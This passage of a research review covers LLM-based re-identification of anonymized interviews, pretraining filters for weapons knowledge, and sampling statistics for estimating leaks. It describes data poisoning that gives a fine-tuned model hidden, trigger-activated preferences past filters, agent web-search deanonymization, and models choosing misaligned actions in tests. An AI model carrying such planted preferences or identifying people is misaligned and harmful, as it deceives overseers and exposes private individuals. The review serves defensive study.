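| Those 15 and ten others | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| A random five of the 15 | 44% | 64% | 22% |
| Presidio's general list | 56% | 84% | 26% |

Adding ten irrelevant attributes to the list did far less harm than leaving out relevant ones. With Presidio's list, the loop did worse than Presidio itself on stated details and cost far more to run. An operator who is unsure what to include should therefore prefer a list that is too long.

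A model can also write the list of identifying details. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, started with eight standard attributes and had a model with web access add whatever else might identify the speaker in each document. They tested this on 53 real interviews from a public collection with the names already removed. They had managed to identify the speaker in each one, or at least narrow the possibilities down to a few people.

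Three attacking models then searched the web for the speakers. Depending on the model, they succeeded on 26 to 40 of the 53 interviews after Presidio had masked them, 10 to 12 after the original loop, and 0 to 7 after the version with tailored lists. The tailored version also rewrites text differently, but the researchers attribute most of the extra protection to the lists. The tailored version kept 72% to 76% of the information they had marked as useful for research.

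### Other languages and local formats

Krčo and colleagues repeated the standard-form test in Spanish and Chinese with 50 profiles. Presidio's re-identification rate rose from 48% in English to 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese, even though they had switched it to name-recognition models for those languages. The rate stayed between 24% and 26% for GPT-4.1 and between 14% and 16% for Azure.

Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*, adapted the benchmark to Malaysia. They used Malaysian census data, names, addresses and identity numbers, and wrote the texts in Malaysian English and in Malay. They tested every tool with its default settings.

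| Tool | English, standard | English, unusual | Malay, standard | Malay, unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 40% | 50% | 52% | 28% |
| OpenAI's Privacy Filter | 18% | 59% | 42% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's prompt | 21% | 24% | 20% | 37% |

Privacy Filter had the lowest risk of any tool on standard English and the highest on unusual Malay. Presidio destroyed most of the Malay text, with a BLEU score of 0.17, and still left 28% of people identifiable. Claude Haiku did well in both languages, and its BLEU scores were at least 0.92. A Malaysian ministry that chose its filter from the standard English results alone could easily pick the wrong one.

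### From facts to a name

RAT-Bench's attacker only guesses facts. To identify the person, a reader must match those facts to someone, and AI agents with web search have made that much easier. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, including the 53 discussed above. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) gave 24 of the interviews with scientists to ordinary AI models with web search. The models linked six interviews to specific publications, which revealed the authors and in some cases identified the speaker.

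Nobody outside Anthropic has the true names, so outside researchers can't use such tests to establish how many identifications the models missed. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, avoided this problem by using a model to write 822 interviews, one for each person in a group whose identities they knew. These people had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to public pages about their work. After the researchers removed the names from the interviews, the five strongest of 15 model set-ups each identified 47% to 48% of the people.

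Wen and Li then tried several defences on 143 interviews that at least one model had solved. The table shows how often, on average, 12 set-ups identified the person.

| Treatment of the interview | Identified |
|---|---|
| No further treatment | 75.1% |
| Presidio | 62.0% |
| Presidio, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Masking passages chosen by a specially trained model | 35.1% |
| Replacing identifying facts with false ones | 34.2% |

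After Presidio masked the interviews, at least one attack set-up still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Presidio had little left to mask because the identifying clues were mostly ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a time period. The specially trained model had learned from records of earlier attacks which phrases helped the attackers. It masked 2.6% of the characters, compared with 0.4% for Presidio.

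### Everyone else in the document

Because a text often describes more than one person, Oh and colleagues scored how well filters protected every person in a text, not just its main subject. They ran the filters on 144 European Court of Human Rights judgments and 151 short synthetic online texts.

Annotators listed up to 15 kinds of personal detail that each original text revealed about each person. A model then tried to infer these details from the filtered text. Oh and colleagues report both the share of all details protected and the average share protected per person. Suppose a judgment reveals eight details about the applicant and two about a former wife, and a filter hides six of the applicant's details and none of the wife's. The filter has protected six of the ten details, or 60%, but the average across the two people is (75% + 0%) ÷ 2, or 37.5%.

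In the judgments, a token classifier masked every mention of 99.7% of the direct identifiers, but protected only 33% of the details. The second score gives a person's sex the same weight as a name, and a judgment reveals a person's sex by using "he", so the score doesn't mean an attacker could identify two thirds of the people.

Oh and colleagues ran the guess-and-edit loop on the judgments and told it to protect the applicant. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the loop protected 47% of the applicant's details but only 36% of everyone's details. With GPT-4.1, a simple masking prompt protected 67% of everyone's details, while the loop protected 36%.

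On the short online texts, the loop protected other people at least as well as it protected the author. For example, changing "Married life with Lisa" to "Life with others" hides something about both spouses. In a court judgment, however, facts about a witness may appear pages away from facts about the applicant, so an operator would have to list each person to protect.

### Placeholders and invented substitutes

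SurrogateShield (Jathanna, 2026) is a program that swaps personal details for invented ones before a message goes to a chatbot, then restores the originals in the reply. Jathanna tested whether an invented substitute makes the original harder to recover than a placeholder such as [NAME] does.

Jathanna prompted Claude Haiku to recover 196 personal details that had been masked in 100 synthetic messages. It recovered none when the details had been replaced with substitutes. It recovered three (1.53%), one name and two places, when Presidio had replaced them with visible placeholders. Jathanna suggests that a placeholder helps the attacker by showing where something is missing.

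Three recoveries are too few to establish a difference between the methods. If both were equally safe, all three would still occur with the placeholder method about one time in eight. Zero recoveries out of 196 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. Some of the three may have come from names Presidio left in the text rather than from inference, since it missed nearly 6% of names in Jathanna's larger test.

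A randomly chosen substitute contains no information about the original, so even a much stronger model can't recover the original from it. But the rest of the message can still identify the person. If a message mentions a dental nurse in Marlby and gives their birthday, changing their name to "Ashley Wise" leaves the birthday, town and job in place.

Wen and Li's false facts had a much larger effect because they replaced clues of that kind. Even then, some models attributed the contradictions to transcription errors and still named the right person. False facts also make an interview less useful for research and can lead an attacker to accuse someone uninvolved.

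### The case that these attacks are overrated

Ochs and Habernal (2026) argue in *The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques* that published attacks look stronger than they are. They think the attacking model often already had the hidden information, from its training or from the researchers, so its success is little evidence about the filter.

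They give examples of three ways this can happen:

- **News reports.** Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus used GPT-4 to identify people in Swiss court rulings, and it succeeded in five of seven cases. But they had given it news articles that named the people.
- **Public knowledge.** Patsakis and Lykousas had GPT-3 recognise celebrities from masked biographies, and it got 59% right. Ochs and Habernal show that a few keywords about Emma Watson are enough for a chatbot to name her, so the rest of the masked biography hardly matters.
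- **Memorised documents.** Lukas and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on original documents and then had them fill in the masks. The models recovered up to 18% of the names in a set of court cases. Models trained on the masked versions recovered none.

Ochs and Habernal don't think synthetic documents solve the problem. A model writing these documents may reproduce real people's details from its training data. The writing model and the attacking model may also share biases. If one tends to generate "James Smith" and the other tends to guess it, the attack succeeds without any clue in the text. Synthetic text may also lack clues that people leave in real writing, which would make attacks less successful than on real documents.

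To reduce these problems, they ran an attack on text that the model was unlikely to have encountered. They used 41 transcripts of travel videos with fewer than 100 views each, all uploaded after the release of the attacking model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They also used English translations of 28 Czech court notices that had been online only briefly at their official addresses. They masked both sets with Presidio and gave the model three guesses for each mask.

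The model recovered 19.1% of the masked items in the video transcripts and 5.5% in the notices. Many of the recovered items were places, which the model could infer from a remark about giant billboards or a New York gift shop. The names it recovered from the transcripts mostly belonged to public or religious figures such as Buddha. It never recovered a video creator's name from an introduction.

In the court notices, the model recovered only about two of 243 masked names, both because Presidio had missed one occurrence of a name. The notice contained the same sentence three times, and Presidio masked the name in only two of them, so the model could copy it from the third. Replacing each detected name with a consistent fake name might have hidden the miss, although a reader comparing the three sentences could have noticed that one name was different.

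These tests have their own weaknesses. The places in the videos are widely described online, and the translation may have affected Presidio's performance on the notices. Ochs and Habernal also used only one prompt and one model, which dates from August 2025, so an attacker today might recover more.

### Which results the critique affects

The critique applies most directly to the court judgments that Oh and colleagues used. The judgments are public, so the attacking model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, may have trained on them and recalled some of the details it appeared to infer. The synthetic half of their documents avoids this problem. The same token classifier protected 60% of the details in the synthetic documents and 33% in the judgments, but the synthetic documents are also much shorter, so memory may explain little of the difference.

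Wen and Li's interviews are new, but information about the people interviewed was already public. Three of the models identified 15% to 28% of these people without web search, so they clearly relied in part on information memorized in training. Search raised the accuracy of every model tested with and without it. The results apply to people with a public profile, and people with little online presence may be much harder to identify.

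RAT-Bench answers part of the objection because its direct identifiers are invented. GPT-4.1 can't have memorised a phone number invented for the test, so if it gives the right number, the filter almost certainly left it readable. Lucky guesses about indirect identifiers are more likely, but they tend to matter less. An attacker who always guesses that a person was born in the United States will usually be right, but the risk calculation gives it little weight because so many people share that birthplace.

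The results for implied details are less reliable. GPT-4.1 both wrote and interpreted the clues, so it may have interpreted them more easily than another reader would. Chew and colleagues' test has the same drawback because they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for both roles. With their first set of implied texts in English, the attacker identified only 5% of people before any filtering. After they strengthened the clues by hand in 61 of the 100 texts, it identified 35%. The result therefore depends heavily on how strong the test's designers make the clues.

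The critique also addresses only whether the filter is to blame, while a publisher has to consider whether readers can identify the person at all. If a reader identifies someone in a court ruling with the help of a newspaper, it's fair not to blame the filter. But EU law requires publishers to consider all the means a reader is reasonably likely to use to identify someone. In an interview, the speaker's job may be public while their complaints about an employer are not, and a reader who finds the name can connect the two.

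Ochs and Habernal conclude that only private text can provide a fair test of the filter, and outside researchers can rarely get any. Their university's ethics board refused to let them use leaked documents. A hospital or ministry, however, can filter a sample of its own unpublished records, run the attack on its own machines, and check every guess against the originals.

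## Removing hazardous material from training data

A developer who wants to keep weapons knowledge out of a language model has no list of the passages to remove, whereas a hospital knows what its filter was supposed to hide and can check an attacker's guesses against it. Instructions for making a nerve agent could appear in a patent, a forum post or an exam answer, and much of the same chemistry is in ordinary textbooks. For such material, developers usually use a document filter, which keeps or drops each document whole.

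Researchers test these filters by training one model on the filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then comparing what the two can do. They need this comparison because the effect of a missed document varies. A missed document on virology may have no effect if a model needs hundreds of them to learn the subject, or a large effect if it contains a step that other sources leave out. In redaction, by contrast, a phone number left in a published file is a leak whatever happens next.

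Hazardous material is easier to remove when the data is labeled. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). A simple rule can exclude these genomes because a genome usually comes with the name of its species, whereas web pages have no label that marks them as dangerous.

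### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe an attempt at Anthropic to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They built six kinds of classifier:

- **String matching** measures how densely a document mentions names on a list of dangerous items.
- **FastText** is a very cheap classifier that learns from labelled examples which words and word pairs are typical of harmful text.
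- **A fine-tuned small language model** learns from the same kind of examples but can use more context.
- **A prompted large model**, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, receives a written definition of harmful content and flags documents that match it.
- **Two "canary" classifiers** compare how well two models predict a document's words. One is an ordinary model, and the other has specialised in weapons text, through either further training or examples in its prompt. If the specialist predicts the document much better, the document is probably harmful.

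The researchers had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they generated some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general exam for language models. A version of the model that doesn't refuse requests wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. The prompted Claude did best, with an F1 of 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned small model at 0.94.

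Running Claude over the whole training corpus would have taken too much compute, so Chen and colleagues used the small model to filter it. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, topping up the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both models in a pair trained on the same number of documents.

Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 percentage points on each figure. The researchers describe this as a 33% reduction because a model that guesses at random scores 25%:

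- without the filter: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above guessing
- with the filter: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above guessing
- reduction: 1 − (5.8 ÷ 8.7) = 33%

The error margins make the reduction more uncertain than the raw scores. If they are standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 44%.

The same scores give a rough estimate of how many questions each model could answer without guessing. If a model guesses at random whenever it can't answer, a score of 33.7% means it could answer about 116 of every 1,000 questions, and a score of 30.8% means it could answer about 77. By this estimate, the filtered model could still answer two thirds as many questions as the unfiltered one. Some of that remaining ability may have come from documents the filter missed and some from harmless science. Even the unfiltered model could answer very few questions without guessing,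 so the result is weak evidence of how the same filter would affect a model that can answer most of them.

At the chosen filter threshold, the researchers found no significant drop in performance on science, prose, code or general knowledge. Results for mathematics were noisier across thresholds.

### When the better classifier made things worse

Chen and colleagues tried to improve the small model's filtering by adding another classifier. One version ran string matching in parallel to flag more documents. This didn't consistently help, perhaps because the small model already caught most documents that mentioned the listed names.

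In another version, the prompted Claude acted as a second step. This combined filter had the best F1, but models trained on its output scored slightly higher on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered data.

If the second step only confirmed or rejected the small model's flags, it could return documents to the dataset but never remove more. That alone wouldn't explain the result, because a checker that recognised 96% of harmful documents would return only 4% of those the small model had caught, and most of the benefit would remain. For the benefit to disappear, Claude must have cleared far more of the real documents than expected from its test score. The slight rise above the unfiltered score may be chance.

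Chen and colleagues suspect that the synthetic test documents were too unlike real training data. All were answers to exam questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the documents it was judging. A web corpus also contains half-extracted tables, forum arguments, and manuals that mention a dangerous procedure once in 50 pages. The researchers add that a prompt may not convey a subtle definition of harm as well as labelled examples do.

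The classifiers' ranking on this test set didn't match the ranking of the models trained on their filtered data, even though the test set's harmful documents came from questions in WMDP, the benchmark used to evaluate those models. A developer choosing between two filters would therefore do better to train small models on the output of each than to rely on a difference of 0.02 in F1 on synthetic text.

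The researchers also read samples of what the classifier had flagged and found the kind of material they wanted to remove. This is evidence of the filter's precision but not its recall.

### A blocklist in front of a classifier

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, published a filter in much more detail. They aimed to remove knowledge of biology that is mostly harmless in itself but close to what someone would need for a biological weapon. Their filter works in two steps:

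1. The software counts how many terms from a blocklist each document contains. A document with fewer than two stays in the dataset without further checks.
2. A document with two or more goes to ModernBERT, a small classifier that the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It processes long documents in chunks, and the software drops the document if any chunk scores above a threshold.

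The blocklist has 6,178 terms. Llama 3.3 70B extracted candidate terms from 15,231 research papers on risky topics, then checked each for relevance. The researchers kept terms that occurred often enough in those papers compared with general biology papers.

Many of the blocklist's terms are also common in harmless text. They include "Newcastle disease virus" and "inactivated vaccine", so if Okafor had written a leaflet about vaccinating hens, the blocklist would probably have flagged it. On a test set that included web pages, only 44% of the documents it flagged contained the unwanted knowledge. The classifier is meant to return harmless documents like the leaflet to the training data.

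The blocklist alone cleared 91.6% of the main training documents, which kept computation low. Building and running the whole filter took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. About two thirds of that went to using Llama to write and label examples for the classifier.

### The blocklist's ceiling

The classifier reviews only the documents that the blocklist flags, so the filter as a whole can't have a higher recall than the blocklist. O'Brien and colleagues measured a blocklist recall of 98.0%, which means that 20 of every 1,000 hazardous documents enter the training data without reaching the classifier. If the classifier caught 95% of the rest, the combined recall would be about 93%.

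Even the 98.0% recall may be too high an estimate for the web. The researchers measured it on held-out papers from the same collection that supplied the blocklist terms, and on papers that a model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. Adding web pages to the test raised recall slightly, to 98.2%, but those pages came from documents the blocklist had already flagged, so it couldn't miss any of them.

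The published counts fit this explanation. The papers and rewrites included 9,782 hazardous documents, and 98.02% of those is 9,588. Adding all 1,027 hazardous web pages gives 10,615 out of 10,809, or 98.21%, the figure the researchers report. Neither percentage therefore measures how many hazardous web pages contain fewer than two listed terms. Measuring that would require checking a sample of the pages that the blocklist cleared.

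Hazardous pages could easily get past a blocklist. An enthusiast might describe a method in everyday words, write in a language the list doesn't cover, or use look-alike letters in the technical terms. A classifier that is run only on pages the blocklist flags would miss these pages, even if it could have recognised the subject.

### What the filtered models could do

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from different versions of the filter and tested the models on the biology questions in WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer to these questions scores 46%, which is far better than random guessing and requires no knowledge of biology. The researchers therefore removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a separate test, the model had to rate each possible answer with the others hidden.

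| Filter | WMDP, options shown | WMDP, options hidden | General knowledge, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Both filtered models did about as well as random guessing when the answer options were hidden, but kept more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the options were shown. Some of that remaining lead may come from skill at multiple-choice tests that still helped after the easiest questions were removed.

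The two versions of the filter protected about equally well, but the blocklist alone dropped many more documents. In the smaller, higher-quality dataset for the last stage of training, the blocklist alone dropped 9.4% of documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 5.0%. Based on the table, keeping the harmless documents that the classifier saved seems to have slightly improved general knowledge.

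The strongest argument for filtering is that it can withstand further training after a model is released. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it, and safeguards added after the original training usually fail within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had removed, and the models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps.

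The researchers don't consider this a large amount in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. They expect good training documents to be harder to obtain than computing power. The WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably require more expertise.

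Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text also did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the removed topics. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of hazardous topics.

Filtering removes knowledge only from the training data, so a user can supply it again in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. When a prompt included the abstract with the answer, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the researchers recommend using both methods. No combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

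A model that can search the web may still find the documents that a filter removed from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read those documents without the model's help. A capable model might still save that person time by explaining or combining the documents.

### Rules alone for a different target

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether models behave worse because their training data contains so many stories about AI behaving badly. They removed discussion of AI with a blocklist and no classifier. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the main training data, close to the 8.4% flagged by O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist, though the two lists target different subjects.

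The filtered model chose the misaligned action in 31% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for the unfiltered one. Each scenario offered two actions, so choosing at random would give 50%. Adding synthetic stories about well-behaved AI, equal to about 1% of the training data, lowered the rate to 9% without any filtering.

Adding text is less promising than removing it for hazardous facts. O'Brien and colleagues mixed false biology into their training data, hoping the model would learn the wrong facts. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the model's score on questions testing hazardous knowledge. The researchers suspect that the documents taught the model enough about the subject's style to guess better.

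### Hiding words instead of dropping documents

Dropping a whole document wastes useful text when only one passage is a problem, such as a single sentence mentioning salmonella in a newspaper article about a greenhouse. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a filter that removes only the problem passages, which is much closer to redaction. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while keeping biology.

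A classifier labels each token as medical or not. The developer can then replace the medical tokens with a marker, or let the model read them without training it to predict them. In models with 521 million parameters, filtering tokens reduced medical ability as much as dropping whole documents did, but it reduced biology ability less.

The difference was much larger in their biggest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford measured how well each filtered model predicted medical text, then calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. It would need about 1/7,000 of the filtered model's computation when medical tokens were replaced, and about 1/30 when whole documents were dropped. Both kinds of filtering brought scores on two medical exams close to chance, so the exams show much less of a difference than the prediction scores do.

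The token classifier performed better despite its lower F1 score (0.89, compared with 0.94 for the document classifier), but the two scores measure different things. Even if a document classifier labels every document correctly, a developer must still either discard a useful article that contains one dangerous paragraph or keep the article with that paragraph in it.

Rathi and Radford also simulated worse classifiers by changing some of the labels at random. When the error rate was low, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold, so the filter removes more text of every kind. In their tests, this removed more of the models' medical ability but also made them worse at other subjects. Larger models recovered more of their ability in those subjects from the remaining text.

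### Whether larger models need fewer misses

Filtering worked better as Rathi and Radford's models grew, but their largest was tiny by current standards. They warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. GPT-2, an earlier model, similarly picked up basic French from the little French quoted on some of the English web pages it was trained on.

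*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the same question as unresolved, along with a harder one. Models can sometimes infer a fact from hints spread over several documents, so a dangerous ability might emerge from the remaining text even if a filter caught every document that was hazardous on its own.

*DETER* (2026) describes a method that removes the documents a classifier flags from ordinary training and uses them to suppress the model's knowledge of the subject. If the classifier misses a document, the model learns from it as usual, and the document may also be absent from the material used for suppression. The researchers tested the method on medical knowledge in models of up to about a billion parameters. They didn't systematically vary the quality of the classifier, so it is unclear how many missed documents the method can tolerate.

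### A hostile supplier

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studies a data supplier who wants to defeat the filter, unlike the writers of the training data discussed so far. In its hypothetical scenario, a company buys a dataset of questions and short answers and fine-tunes a model on it. The supplier wants the model to acquire a hidden preference, for example for Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, without any visible reference to it in the data.

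The researchers applied 11 defences to such datasets before training. One, a control, removed 10% of the examples at random. Others looked for unusual word frequencies or odd clusters of examples, or had another model paraphrase every answer. The judge given the most information was a language model with a full description of the attack, including the target and examples of what to look for.

Draganov and colleagues measured the result by asking the trained model 50 versions of a question about its favourite person, country or religion. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the supplier's target. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

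| Target | Random removal | Informed judge | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

With only 50 questions per cell, differences of about ten points may be due to chance. Paraphrasing seems to weaken the effect for some targets, but none of these defences reliably removed it. The informed judge flagged at most 5.8% of the examples, even though every example came from the hostile supplier.

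Poor design alone doesn't explain why the defences failed. The same kinds of filter caught every example in a dataset with a conspicuous trigger word, and a well-informed judge removed all 1,035 examples of an attack that hid information in the choice of answers, without removing any harmless ones.

Only a classifier trained on poisoned examples for the same four targets completely removed a preference, and no real buyer would have those examples. In tests with GPT-4.1 Mini, it reduced the preference for Stalin to 0%, but the other three remained at 34% to 56%.

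Draganov and colleagues don't know exactly what transmits the preference. They suggest that different models learn similar associations between a subject and subtle patterns of wording, so each of many answers can shift the trained model slightly in the same direction. A filter that looks for objectionable content catches little, because each answer is acceptable.

Training data that passes a content filter can still give a model a hidden preference, so a buyer also needs to know where the data came from and to test the trained model. Asking the model directly about its preferences worked well for the simple attack, though it also raised suspicion of a clean model about 30% of the time. It worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger phrase.

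The result is much weaker evidence about hazardous facts. A small change to a model can shift its preference among a few familiar options, but a laboratory procedure consists of many exact details, and nobody has shown that innocent-looking answers can teach a model those details in this way. A supplier who wants to teach the procedure would normally have to write it out somewhere in the data, where a filter could detect it.

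O'Brien and colleagues propose a similar distinction. They think filtering works for precise knowledge from a small share of documents, and works less well for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can learn from almost any part of its training data. Tice and colleagues did change a tendency by filtering, so the distinction isn't absolute.

The experiment also gave the supplier unusual control, since in the main tests the supplier provided the entire fine-tuning dataset. In further tests, the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, so someone who contributes a few pages to a corpus of hundreds of millions is in a much weaker position. Draganov and colleagues didn't test that case or whether human reviewers could spot the poisoned answers.

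### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely judge how well a commercial developer's filter works. O'Brien and colleagues found that by 2025 several large developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they tested the result.

Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model card for an open-weight model mentions filtering "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told the magazine that AI companies avoid disclosing such details for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns.

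Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters that removed sexual content and scrubbed sensitive PII from all the pretraining data for Beam, an open-weight model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The section on filtering gives no recall figure or estimate of what remained. At this scale, a filter with high recall can still miss a great deal. If the data had contained a billion sensitive items, a filter with 99.9% recall would have left a million of them.

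Reflection AI plans to add filters for individual kinds of harm. It tested Beam's knowledge of hazardous subjects, and on the text questions of a virology test, Beam scored 52%, while human experts scored 21.1%. The company doesn't report a score for a version of Beam trained on unfiltered data, so the result can't show whether the existing filters removed any of this knowledge.

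## Measuring misses across millions of documents

Nobody can count the sensitive items left in 23.8 trillion tokens by reading them all, and a ministry that releases a million pages has the same problem on a smaller scale. No one has labelled the misses in advance, and they are rare if the filter works well, so a reviewer who opens released documents at random may read for days without finding one. How much this shows about the filter depends on how many documents the reviewer opened and how they were chosen.

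### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose people closely read n documents drawn at random from a planned release and find no leaks. If p is the leak rate across the whole release, each sampled document is clean with probability 1 − p, so all n are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the publisher can rule out with 95% confidence any leak rate that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The borderline case is

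(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For a small leak rate, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean documents, the leak rate could still be 0.1%, which means 1,000 leaking documents in a release of a million. Ruling out more than 10 leaking documents requires a limit of 0.001%, and therefore a clean sample of about 300,000 documents. The exact number is nearer 240,000, because a sample that large covers much of the release. At the 1,000 pages a day that the US Justice Department asked of its Epstein reviewers, 300,000 one-page documents would take one person 300 working days.

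If the sample does contain leaks, the limit rises:

| Leaking documents found among 3,000 | Best estimate per million | Upper limit per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 333 | 1,580 |
| 2 | 667 | 2,100 |
| 5 | 1,667 | 3,500 |

These limits assume that the reviewers notice every leak. If they notice only 90%, the limit after 3,000 apparently clean documents is about 1,100.

HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* describes a test in which an AI system made 148,813 redactions on 13,089 pages of public records. Human reviewers then found no unredacted names, personal addresses or identifying numbers in the pages they checked. If they checked 300 randomly chosen pages, up to 1% of the total, or about 130 pages, could still contain one. If they checked 3,000, the limit would be about 13.

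Counting complaints is a much weaker method. Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, put the redaction errors in the Epstein files at ".001 percent of all the materials", according to PBS's *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files*. He said the Justice Department corrected an error whenever a victim or their lawyer reported one. But 0.001% of the 3.5 million pages would be 35, and the department took down several thousand documents and media items, though some of those may not have needed correcting. Complaints reveal only errors that somebody has already found, and few victims could search millions of pages.

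A publisher can also get a clean sample by chance if it tests enough of them. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes this problem in legal work, where a team may test a sample, go back to work if it fails, and repeat until one passes. Suppose a filter leaks in 1% of documents and none of the fixes between tests help. A sample of 300 documents will be clean only about 5% of the time, but the chance of at least one clean sample in ten attempts is about 40%. A publisher should therefore report every sample it tested, including those that failed.

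### The elusion test

Lawyers have dealt with a similar problem for years. In US civil cases, each side has to hand over the relevant documents it holds, which may be scattered among millions of others. Lawyers often use software that learns from reviewers' decisions and puts the documents most likely to be relevant first. When relevant documents become scarce, the reviewers stop. They then read a random sample of the discarded documents to check what they missed. The share of the sample that is relevant is called elusion.

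The usual sample is 2,399 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces this number to a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence, and calls the profession's attachment to it "an odd fixation". A two-point margin is too wide when the publisher wants to know whether one document in a thousand leaks. If none of the 2,399 documents is relevant, the rule of three gives a tighter limit, with elusion probably below 0.125%.

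People easily mistake low elusion for high recall. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues give an example in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* of a million documents, of which 100,000 are relevant. A review selects 100,000 documents, 55,000 of them relevant. The other 45,000 relevant documents are among the 900,000 discarded, so elusion is only 5%, but recall is 55%.

The estimate is also imprecise when relevant documents are rare. In another of their examples, reviewers sample 1,500 of 491,500 discarded documents and find 10 relevant ones. The best estimate of recall is 67%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 41% to 83%.

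A publisher of redacted text can use elusion more directly, because it is the leak rate of the documents in the pile. But the pile must include everything that will be released. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* discusses a test by the law firm Redgrave in which the pile was incomplete. A team of 24 people, using software that learned from their decisions, reviewed 45,004 documents from an opioid archive. Their elusion sample contained no relevant documents, so the software reported a recall of 100%. An expert then read 1,000 documents drawn from the whole collection, without knowing how the team had classified them. Recall on this sample was 64%. Many of the missed documents weren't in the pile that the elusion test sampled, because the team had read them and wrongly marked them as irrelevant.

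O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, found a similar gap when ten barristers reviewed documents from an Irish lawsuit. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* lists five of their results in which the elusion test estimated recall 16 to 36 percentage points higher than a sample that also covered documents the barristers had read. Both sources have an interest in the outcome, since two of O'Halloran's co-authors developed a rival to the software that came with the elusion test, and the lawyer who wrote the ACEDS article advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks. However, the Redgrave result is consistent with these findings, and judges in large cases over insulin prices and assaults on Uber passengers have refused to accept an elusion sample alone.

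A redaction filter's operator could make the same mistake by sampling only documents in which the filter found nothing. In the Bordeaux hospital test, sampling only the notes that the best model marked as anonymous would have excluded 34 of the 63 notes that leaked, because the model had returned redacted versions of those 34.

### Reading more of the risky documents

With a simple random sample, reviewers spend most of their time on documents that are unlikely to contain leaks. They can find more leaks by oversampling long files, bad scans, or documents on which two filters disagree, but they then have to correct for the oversampling when they estimate the overall miss rate.

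Suppose a release contains 900,000 short messages and 100,000 long files. Reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen messages and 2,000 randomly chosen files.

| | Documents | Read | Leaks found | Documents each leak represents | Estimated leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 900,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 900 | 900 |
| Long files | 100,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 50 | 2,000 |

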